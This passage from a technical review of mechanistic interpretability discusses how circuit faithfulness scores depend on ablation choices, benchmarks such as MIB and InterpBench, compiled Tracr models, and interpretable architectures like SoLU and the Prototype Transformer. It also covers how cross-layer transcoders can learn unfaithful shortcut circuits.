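Wang and colleagues also used their description of the circuit to make a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink, the model rated the wrong name more likely than the right one 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 percent. The prediction was right, although Wang and colleagues concede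 that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

The figure of 87 percent is specific to one way of measuring. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit fixed and varied the test:

- Ablating individual connections between components, instead of whole heads, gave substantially higher scores. When they also kept the circuit's token positions, the median was well over 100 percent.
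- Replacing activations with values from a single corrupted prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.
- Ablating heads outside the circuit at every position, and ignoring the positions at which the circuit's own heads work, also lowered the scores.
- Computing the averages from more corrupted prompts raised the scores.

The circuit's score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after calculating the percentage recovered. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives a score of 100 percent. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores when they calculated the percentages first.

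The circuit can also match the model on average while matching it poorly on many individual prompts. The middle half of the per-prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores can become this large when the model's own logit difference is near zero.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever computes it. Mean ablation over prompts with other names leaves that information in place, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Both methods are reasonable, but a faithfulness score means little unless researchers say which one they used.

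Ablation can also put the network in states that never occur when it runs normally, even when every replacement value comes from a real prompt. Testing this circuit means replacing the outputs of most heads at once while the remaining heads process a different prompt, and that combination may not occur on any single prompt.

### A common benchmark

Researchers now compare circuit-finding methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced to replace improvised evaluations. It covers indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Every prompt comes with a fixed corrupted version, so everyone uses the same replacements.

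The benchmark defines a circuit's score relative to an empty circuit, in which every component is ablated:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one, and 1 means that it matches the model. Researchers submit circuits of several sizes, and the benchmark combines their scores into two measures:

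$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

where $k$ is the fraction of the model's connections in the circuit. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well. CMD, the circuit-model distance, rewards circuits that behave like the model, and 0 is the best value. Mueller and colleagues separated the two because earlier papers had used "faithfulness" for both.

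*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition on the benchmark. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75. Edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, scored 0.29 using mean ablation and 0.03 using the corrupted prompts. The benchmark also tests circuits with the corrupted prompts, so this gap supports Miller and colleagues' warning that the choice of ablation affects which circuit looks right.

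The best entries reached 0.02. Some averaged the estimates of several methods, and others discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts. These improvements are small, and the measure gives little weight to small circuits. A method could recover nothing with circuits containing less than 2 percent of the connections and lose only about 0.02, even though people have the best chance of understanding circuits that small.

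CPR has a different problem as a measure of explanation, because a circuit can score highly by behaving differently from the model. The highest score on the same task was 2.43, meaning the circuits favoured the correct name far more strongly than the model did. A circuit can score this high by leaving out heads that reduce the model's preference for the correct name. Leaving them out helps to identify the parts that support a behaviour, but the resulting circuit misdescribes the model.

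### Prompts of a different form

The benchmark's private test set uses names and objects that don't appear in its public data, so the low CMD scores show that these circuits transfer to new names in the same kind of sentence. Transfer to other kinds of sentence is less certain. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that researchers had rarely tested circuits on prompts unlike those used to find them.

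In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote variants of each task that changed its grammar, complexity or subject matter, for example by adding a third person or replacing names with letters. They automatically found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the other variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise.

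In GPT-2 small, circuits transferred in only one direction for six of the seven pairs of indirect-object variants, and in neither direction for the seventh. Across all three models tested, 3 of 21 pairs transferred both ways, 14 one way and 4 neither way. One-way transfer may simply mean that the circuit for a harder variant contains the circuit for an easier one. The test also didn't use Wang and colleagues' 26 heads, so it doesn't show directly how far their circuit carries over. Still, these results make it risky to speak of "the" circuit for a task after testing one family of sentences.

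A high score doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism, either. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with prompts about which object is in which box. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes, so the model seems to use different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet a circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. Nearly all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. A researcher who saw only the scores might have mistaken it for one shared mechanism.

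The order of the names matters even within the original templates. The example prompt has the form ABBA (Mary, John, John, Mary), while BABA prompts mention John first. Miller and colleagues measured higher faithfulness on BABA prompts. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), features from sparse autoencoders largely matched Wang and colleagues' classes of heads, with subtle differences between the two orders. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt and finds that the circuits cluster by order, although they reuse many of the same signals.

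*Query Circuits* (2025) looks for the circuits behind individual answers and tests whether they are sufficient and necessary. With these circuits removed, the rest of the model scored close to random circuits, which supports the claim that they were necessary.

### The model's mistakes

All these scores mostly reflect prompts that the model gets right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits also reproduce the model's errors. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 indirect-object prompts, too few to change an average score much.

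They first confirmed that the circuit's score depends heavily on the ablation method. On a scale where 1 matches the model, Wang and colleagues' circuit scored 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.644 with values from a corrupted prompt, and 0.906 with constants trained to keep the output close to the model's. With mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5 percent of the prompts that the model got right but on only 15.2 percent of those it got wrong. It gave the correct name on the other errors, so it describes how the model solves the task much better than it describes the model's full behavior, including its mistakes.

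Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by equally narrow margins, because any small disturbance might reverse a choice that close. The gap between errors and correct answers remained in every indirect-object circuit they tested.

They then searched for missing parts and added 63 pairs of a head and a position, more than twice as many as in the original circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3 to 98.9 percent. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced at most 41.3 percent of the errors. Shifting the scores towards the subject's name reproduced 20.4 percent.

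Some of the added heads carry information about the object being given. In a sentence with "gave a bone to", Zhang and colleagues replaced only the information the added heads took from "bone" with the corresponding information for "snack". Such replacements restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. Holding the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs fixed removed the correction in 68 of those 107 cases, so in those cases the object's influence passed through heads that Wang and colleagues had described as signalling which name to avoid. Zhang and colleagues could not determine which property of the object word causes the mistake.

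## Small networks whose algorithm is known in advance

Nobody knows GPT-2's complete algorithm for choosing between "Mary" and "John", so researchers can only score a proposed circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. To check directly whether an explanation is faithful, they need a network whose mechanism they already know. They can set its weights with a program, train it to contain a chosen circuit, or make it small enough to test every possible explanation.

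### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to a transformer's parts. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately and becomes a feed-forward block. A `select` operation chooses which positions to read from, and `aggregate` averages the values at those positions. Together these two become an attention head.

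This program computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr first builds a graph of these operations and computes which values each can take. It then translates each operation into a block and assigns the blocks to layers. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream and writes the weight matrices. Here the stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input embedding, including the token, its position and a constant 1, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

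On the input "x a c x", preceded by a beginning marker, the model computes:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, written by the first feed-forward block | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention weight on each token so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| `frac_prevs`, written by the second attention block | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the last position, the head gives each of the four tokens a weight of 1/4. Two of them have an `is_x` of 1, so the answer is 2/4. The first attention block and the last feed-forward block do nothing. They exist only because every layer must contain one block of each kind.

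A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100, which leaves almost no weight on unselected tokens. When a program selects no token, the head attends to the beginning marker, which makes the marker an attention sink by design.

For this model, the program determines what every recorded value means and whether the answer depends on it. The answer does not depend on the first attention block, so an interpretability tool that rated the block important would be wrong.

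Compiled models are much easier to read than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, they have no layer normalisation, and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The counting model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14.

Compressing a program that sorts numbers changed its algorithm. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 means the same direction. The original had a separate dimension for each position a token might move to, while the compressed model seemed to store that position as a single number. The program was therefore no longer an exact description of the network, even though the training had penalised differences at every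 layer.

### Training a network to contain a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wanted models with a known circuit and realistic weights. They started from interchange intervention training, which applies activation patching to both a known algorithm and a new network. The experimenter first assigns each part of the algorithm to a part of the network. During training, the experimenter copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, in both models, and adjusts the network until its output matches the algorithm's.

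This method does not test the parts of the network that the experimenter did not assign to the algorithm. Suppose a network should compute $3x + 2$, and its output is $A + B + C + 2$, with $A = 3x$, $B = x$ and $C = -x$. The experimenter has assigned only $A$. With $x = 1$, the output is 5. Copying $A$ from a run with $x = 4$ gives 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14, as the algorithm predicts. But copying only $B$ from that run gives 3 + 4 − 1 + 2 = 8 instead of 5, so a part outside the supposed circuit also affects the output.

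Gupta and colleagues added a training penalty for any change in the output when they patch a part of the network that isn't assigned to a step of the known algorithm. They call this method strict interchange intervention training. They trained the main models until, on held-out data, patching the assigned parts always had the predicted effect and patching the unassigned parts never changed the answer. Without the penalty, the unassigned parts affected the output.

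Of the benchmark's 86 models, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit in a 6-layer transformer. In the plotted example, the weights were distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than like Tracr's. What counts as the circuit still depends on the ablation method, because parts outside the known circuit had no effect under mean ablation but some effect under zero ablation.

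They then ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models and scored how well each separated the true circuit's connections from the rest. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to switch off. A randomly chosen ACDC result is better than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing result about 74 percent of the time. Earlier comparisons on circuits that people had found by hand had not shown a difference between the two methods, so knowing the true circuits helped tell them apart.

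Edge attribution patching did poorly on InterpBench, although it came close to the best score on GPT-2's indirect-object task in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The GPT-2 score measures whether a circuit behaves like the model, which it can do without containing the connections that the model uses, whereas InterpBench checks the connections themselves.

Edge attribution patching's poor result may also be an artefact of how Gupta and colleagues trained the models. The method relies on gradients, which they found were very small, possibly because training had continued until the interventions worked perfectly. A variant that averages gradients over several intermediate points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

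### Several explanations that fit

InterpBench has one right answer because its makers built it in, but an ordinary trained network may not, even if researchers can test every candidate. Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied this in small networks trained on toy tasks, where all the explanations can be enumerated, as *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) explains. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues found multiple circuits with zero error in the same network, multiple interpretations of the same circuit, and multiple algorithms that matched the same network under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

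A network small enough to check by hand shows how this can happen. Suppose it computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has four neurons and answers "yes" when the total in the last column is above 0.5:

| Inputs $a, b$ | $n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ | $n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$ | $n_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)$ | $n_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | $n_1+n_2+n_3-2n_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
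| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 16 ways to keep some of the neurons and set the others to zero, six compute XOR without error. Two of the six fail if any other neuron is set to zero. One consists of $n_1$ and $n_2$, which check whether either input is larger than the other. The other consists of $n_3$ and $n_4$, which add the inputs and cancel the sum when both are 1. These two circuits use different algorithms, yet both are perfectly faithful on all four inputs.

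A single circuit can also have more than one interpretation. The neuron $n_3$ could represent "at least one input is on" or "the number of inputs that are on", and either description accounts for the network's answers.

An explanation can be useful without being unique, but only when the competing explanations agree about the inputs and interventions that matter to the user. Someone who only wants to predict this network's answers on the four inputs can use either circuit. But someone who believed the account with $n_1$ and $n_2$ might delete those neurons to stop the network computing XOR, and it would still compute XOR with the other two. The circuits also give different outputs on some new inputs. When both inputs are 0.5, the first circuit gives 0, while the second circuit and the full network give 1. Being able to use either circuit for prediction also doesn't help someone who wants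 to know how the network reaches its answer.

Stricter tests can rule out some of the competitors. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would reject both two-neuron circuits, because the full network still works after losing either pair. It would accept the circuit with all four neurons, but it would not determine what $n_3$ means.

It is less clear how serious the problem is in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied prompt statistics while keeping the task fixed, and found structurally different circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. It concluded that the circuits were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also ran a functional test and concluded that its circuits were not interchangeable.

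*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when it had high confidence, so whether a circuit is unique can depend on the prompt.

### Replacement networks that skip a step

Researchers often trace circuits in a replacement network instead of the language model itself. One such replacement, a transcoder, is trained on recorded activations to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses many features, only a few of which are active at once. The resulting circuits describe the replacement, so researchers then have to show that the original model works the same way.

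In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can write to that layer's output and to the outputs of all later layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give the prediction for layer $l$ as

$$\hat{y}^l = \sum_{l' \le l} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, a^{l'}$$

where $a^{l'}$ contains the feature activations at layer $l'$, and the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{l' \to l}$ maps them to the output of layer $l$. If several layers strengthen the same signal, one feature can represent all of that work. Transcoders trained separately for each layer would show a chain of near-copies instead.

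The same freedom lets a feature skip over a real step. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrated this on a network whose weights they set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with inputs of 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

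and the second layer has one:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), both pairs differ. Then $e$ and $g$ are 1, $f$ and $h$ are 0, and $i$ is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one pair differs, the sum is 1 and $i$ is 0. The network has to compute the intermediate results before it can combine them.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. When training penalised active features strongly enough, the transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature, replacing the two-step circuit with a one-step lookup table. Four first-layer features each activated on one of the four combinations that make the whole expression true. Each wrote the correct intermediate values through one decoder and the final answer through the other. Four more features handled the false cases.

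Comparing outputs on these 16 inputs can't reveal the difference, but an intervention can. Cutting the second layer's connection to $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ breaks the original network, whereas the final answer in the transcoder's circuit doesn't depend on that connection. Inputs outside these 16 can also reveal how the original works. If $a = 3$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, then $e$ is 3 and $i$ is 2, so the original gives a positive answer although $c$ and $d$ are equal. A table of the 16 combinations gives no reason to expect this mistake.

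### Why training rewards the shortcut

The transcoder's training objective adds up the reconstruction error over all layers and penalises active features, but has no term for preserving the intermediate steps. Activating a separate feature in a later layer increases the number of active features, while letting an already active first-layer feature write to that layer does not.

Some versions also penalise the size of a feature's decoder vectors, but they still penalise one feature with several decoder vectors less than several features with one each. The usual penalty joins all of a feature's decoder vectors into one long vector and takes its length. Four decoder vectors of length 1 then count as $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features with one such vector each would count as 4. Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths layer by layer, or letting features write only to the next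 few layers, but they had not tested either remedy.

A transcoder's sparsity penalty applies only to features that are active on a given input, so the transcoder can keep thousands of specialised features with little penalty, provided that few of them respond at once. The penalty may therefore do little to discourage the shortcut of a shallow lookup table, even though the table usually needs many more features than a step-by-step computation.

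### Evidence from language models

If this account is right, cross-layer transcoders should concentrate their activity in early layers. Lange and colleagues trained one on GPT-2 small and compared it with per-layer transcoders trained the same way. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer version had similar numbers throughout. The comparison is fairly well controlled because the two differed mainly in which layers their features could write to.

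They also traced circuits in Google's Gemma 2 2B. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contributions to the model's top prediction came from features in the first two layers, while with the per-layer transcoders the contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers. But different groups had trained the two kinds of transcoder, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap.

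The per-layer and cross-layer circuits gave conflicting accounts of how Gemma continues the MIT software licence's "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer circuit combined features for words about selling with features for lists of present-tense verbs, which suggests that the model was using general grammar alongside a memorised phrase. In the cross-layer circuit, Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the verb-list features. That circuit connected the answer mostly to features that identify individual tokens or are active almost everywhere, which suggests pure memorisation.

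They then tested those features outside the licence. The features responded on 11 of 20 new prompts containing verb lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made Gemma predict "selling" instead of "sell", and a similar intervention worked on a licence the researchers had invented. This is good evidence that the features affect verb forms, but they need a more precise description because they missed nine of the 20 verb lists. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer account could still be correct and that the intermediate structure may be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

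Per-layer transcoders can learn structure that the original network lacks. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained single-layer transcoders on a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Normally they learned exactly these two kinds of feature. He then made 5 percent of the training data a single repeated point with 1 in its first three dimensions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that detected this point and produced all three outputs, because activating one feature incurred a lower sparsity penalty than activating three. The original network processes the point like any other.

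This error is visible in the derivatives. Slightly changing the second input never changes the first output in the original network, but it does in the transcoder near the repeated point, because both dimensions feed the same feature. When Olah added a penalty for mismatched derivatives, the memorising feature disappeared, though some of the other features remained slightly distorted. He describes the results as very preliminary and doubts that an exact match would be desirable in real models, where superposition probably blurs the derivatives.

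Later results on a larger model support only part of Lange and colleagues' prediction. Zhuo and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B with a fixed budget of 360 active features per token across 36 layers, an average of 10 per layer. The third layer received 13.8, although early layers are easy to reconstruct, and the last received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to features being able to write to later layers with little penalty. But layer 16, where reconstruction is hardest, received the most features, 14.4, so the transcoders had not moved everything to the start. Counting active features also can't show whether those in the middle layers match the model's real steps.

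### What toy results can establish

A single toy network can be a counterexample to a general claim. In Lange and colleagues' network, a sparse replacement reproduces every output but uses the wrong mechanism, so good reconstruction alone can't establish faithfulness in a large model either. But one example isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

The shortcut is also unusually easy here because there are only 16 inputs. With 15 pairs instead of two, every pair would differ in 32,768 combinations. A lookup table with one feature for each combination would need as many features as Zhuo and colleagues gave each layer of their Qwen3-8B transcoder, while the step-by-step method would need only 31 neurons. Full lookup tables therefore seem unlikely for complicated computations, although a transcoder could still use shortcuts for common inputs and make errors on the rest.

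Success on a toy model is similarly limited as evidence for an interpretability method. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models a minimum bar, because a method may exploit their tidy structure. Failure is also inconclusive, although Gupta and colleagues argue that methods that fail on InterpBench won't give faithful results on the most advanced models. Some methods may rely on properties that only naturally trained models have, perhaps including larger gradients than those in InterpBench. A failure on InterpBench is still a good reason to look for the cause before using the method on a larger model.

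Toy models can also suggest what to test in a large model. If a cross-layer transcoder shows an early feature contributing directly to the answer, researchers can use hooks to stop later layers from reading the output of the layers in between. If the answer changes, the transcoder's circuit has probably left out a step. Researchers can run this test without knowing the model's whole algorithm, but they need to find the activations that carry the intermediate result.

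## Transformers rebuilt so that single units can be read

A transcoder can misdescribe the model it imitates. Changing the model itself avoids this risk because the readable units are part of the network that computes the answer. But people can still mislabel those units, and the rest of the network may carry information that the readable units don't.

### Neurons that compete

In an ordinary feed-forward block, a function called GELU multiplies each neuron's input $x$ by roughly $\mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$, a factor that depends on that neuron alone. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced this factor with a softmax over the whole layer:

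$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

The neurons now suppress one another's outputs. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it. The Anthropic team hoped this would discourage superposition.

Models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a layer normalisation after the SoLU removed this penalty, and models of up to 50 billion parameters then matched ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

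Some of the authors measured readability by looking at text snippets on which a neuron fired strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest firings. In models of 1 to 40 layers, rebuilding raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35 to about 60 percent. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33 to 42 percent, which could be chance because they tested only 60 neurons from each version.

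The extra normalisation worried Elhage and colleagues because it rescales each vector to a standard size and so can undo the shrinking. For example, SoLU reduces a feature spread over four neurons as (1, −1, 1, −1) to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). The normalisation then subtracts the mean of 0.19, which leaves ±0.25, and divides by 0.25, which restores (1, −1, 1, −1). The next matrix receives the spread feature at full strength, although a hook on the SoLU output records only weak activations.

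One author looked for this effect in a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, texts that did not fit were much more common after the normalisation than before it. The check was informal and unblinded, but it fits the theory that superposition returns through small activations. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, but warned that someone who read only its activations might wrongly believe they understood the whole layer.

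They later became more pessimistic about their ratings too, since a neuron's strongest examples don't show what it responds to when it fires weakly. They had better evidence for a few neurons. In a one-layer model, for example, one neuron fires on base64 (binary data encoded as text), and its output weights raise the logits of random mixed-case strings. The neuron's effect on the output therefore supports its label, though the paper reports no experiment that switches a named neuron off. Anthropic's team then turned to sparse autoencoders, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used in *Towards Monosemanticity* to extract features from an ordinary one-layer transformer.

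### Prototype channels instead of attention

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention, which SoLU leaves unchanged. Its model, ProtoT, keeps the layout of Meta's LLaMA 3 but uses 32 learned vectors called prototypes in each layer instead of self-attention. Each prototype $P_k$ controls a channel that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones.

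A token at position $j$ first divides itself among the channels according to its similarity to each prototype:

$$w_{jk} = \mathrm{softmax}_k\!\left(\frac{x_j \cdot P_k}{\tau_w}\right)$$

The softmax runs over prototypes, so a token's 32 write weights sum to 1. The learned number $\tau_w$ controls how evenly the token spreads them. At position $i$, channel $k$ then holds a weighted average of everything that earlier tokens wrote:

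$$m_{ik} = \frac{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_{jk}\, V x_j}{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_{jk}}$$

The factor $\beta_k$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the channel forgets. Finally, the current token reads from the channels with a second set of weights:

$$y_i = U \sum_k r_{ik}\, m_{ik}, \qquad r_{ik} = \mathrm{softmax}_k\!\left(\frac{W x_i \cdot P_k}{\tau_r}\right)$$

$U$, $V$ and $W$ are learned matrices. Suppose a channel has $\beta_k = 0.5$ and only two tokens have written to it, the token two positions back with a weight of 0.8 and the previous token with a weight of 0.2. Their coefficients are 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the channel contains two thirds of the older token's value and one third of the newer one's.

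A hook can record which tokens write to each prototype, which tokens read from it, and how long the channel retains information. A channel's half-life is $-\ln 2/\ln \beta_k$ tokens, or about 7 for $\beta_k = 0.9$ and 69 for $\beta_k = 0.99$. Channels with short half-lives tended to respond to local elements such as punctuation and common function words. Read weights tended to peak one token before write weights. In the phrase "fall protection systems", one prototype's read weight peaked at "fall" and its write weight at "protection". Yordanov and colleagues interpret this as a prediction of the next topic, followed by an update when it arrives.

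These weights describe the routing, much as an attention pattern does. The content that moves is $V x_j$, an unlabelled vector of 256 numbers in the largest model, and the feed-forward blocks are standard. Because of the division in the second equation, multiplying all of a channel's write weights by 0.01 would leave its contents unchanged. A channel labelled "women" therefore returns a full-strength average even in a text about plumbing, and someone who looked only at the read weights could wrongly conclude that the text mentions women.

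### Cost and quality

The computation in self-attention grows with the square of the text's length, while ProtoT's grows in proportion to the length. To move forward one token, ProtoT adds the latest token's contribution to the numerator and denominator of $m_{ik}$ and multiplies both by $\beta_k$, so each new token takes the same time and memory however long the text is.

ProtoT is faster than an otherwise identical model with self-attention only on long texts. When training on 256-token sequences in batches of 32, ProtoT completed 25.2 steps per second and the self-attention model completed 55.1, because programmers have heavily optimised attention code. When generating text, ProtoT became faster once the sequence reached about 32,000 tokens.

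Yordanov and colleagues trained their largest models, with 12 layers and a width of 512, on a web dataset of about 250 million tokens. They compared ProtoT with the self-attention version and two other designs whose compute grows linearly with input length, Mamba and DeltaNet. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the Elo ratings come from a language model that judged pairs of generated texts.

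| Model | Perplexity | GLUE average | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention (LLaMA-style) | 25.8 | 71.6 | 975 |
| Mamba | 26.5 | 68.6 | 1,042 |
| ProtoT | 29.5 | 67.6 | 1,021 |
| DeltaNet | 31.5 | 64.5 | 962 |

The judge preferred ProtoT's texts to the self-attention model's, but ProtoT's lead of 46 Elo points corresponds to winning only about 57 percent of comparisons.

ProtoT also made poor use of longer contexts. In smaller models, extending the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens lowered the self-attention model's perplexity from 62.7 to 61.9 but raised ProtoT's from 80.7 to 83.0. Each ProtoT layer has to compress all the preceding context into 32 averages. Doubling the model's width, which makes those averages larger, reduced the 83.0 to 70.2. The narrow channels are meant to make the model readable by forcing each prototype to specialise, but they probably also weaken it on long texts.

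### Naming and editing the prototypes

To name the prototypes, Yordanov and colleagues collected the ten sequences that activated each one most and gave GPT-5.1 the most active tokens. GPT-5.1 proposed a theme and rated from 1 to 10 how clearly the theme stood apart from others. Prototypes averaged 6.5, attention heads in the self-attention model 5.0, and features from a sparse autoencoder trained on that model 5.5 or 5.9, depending on how the researchers selected them. A null baseline scored 3.2.

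The average prototype still had 3.9 unrelated themes in its ten strongest sequences, so a one-word label often leaves a lot out. The test also uses only the strongest examples, a weakness that Elhage and colleagues found in their own ratings. GPT-5.1 did not have to predict where a prototype would activate in new text.

The editing experiments are a better test of the names. Yordanov and colleagues chose a "female" prototype, a "male" prototype and a control from the same layer. They zeroed the write weights of one prototype at a time and measured the change in the probability of "women" or "girls". One test sentence, about inequality in sport, was the text in the web dataset that most activated the female prototype. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote six more like it. The table gives the changes for "women" relative to the original probability, omitting two sentences where that probability was below 1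 percent.

| Subject of the sentence | Original probability | Female prototype off | Male prototype off | Control off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality in sport | 3.21% | −16.60% | +16.95% | +2.30% |
| Science and technology | 4.24% | +1.43% | +7.09% | +0.35% |
| Protection from violence | 13.54% | −2.29% | −1.03% | −0.22% |
| Equal opportunities | 10.14% | +3.45% | +2.20% | +0.49% |
| Climate change | 11.87% | −1.65% | −2.61% | −0.32% |

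The result on the first sentence matches the labels, although in absolute terms the probability fell only from 3.2 to 2.7 percent. Switching off the female prototype changed the probability by an average of +0.2 percent on the other four sentences. The clear effect therefore comes from a sentence that the researchers chose because it activated the prototype. For "girls", the average change without that sentence was −1.0 percent, which is in the expected direction but small.

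The two ways of closing the channel also give different results. Setting the read weights to zero should remove the same term from the equation for $y_i$ as setting the write weights to zero, but on the sport sentence, zeroing the read weights raised the probability of "women" by 7.57 percent. The −16.60 percent change is hard to interpret until someone explains the difference.

A prototype labelled "New Zealand" passed more convincingly. As predicted, switching off its write weights lowered the probability of "Zealand" in all four test sentences, though four is a small sample. The drop averaged 10 percent and was 21.5 percent in a sentence about the explorer Abel Tasman.

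Yordanov and colleagues also trained ProtoT from three random starting points and found a prototype for COVID-19 or disease each time, which is good evidence that similar groupings recur. The results of editing the prototypes are less encouraging. The summary reports a mean change of −4.52 percent in the probability of "COVID", but that mean uses only the most negative of the three models' results for each sentence. The averages for the individual models are +0.2, −0.6 and −0.1 percent. In one model, switching off the COVID prototype made "COVID" 27 percent more likely in a sentence about hospital ventilators.

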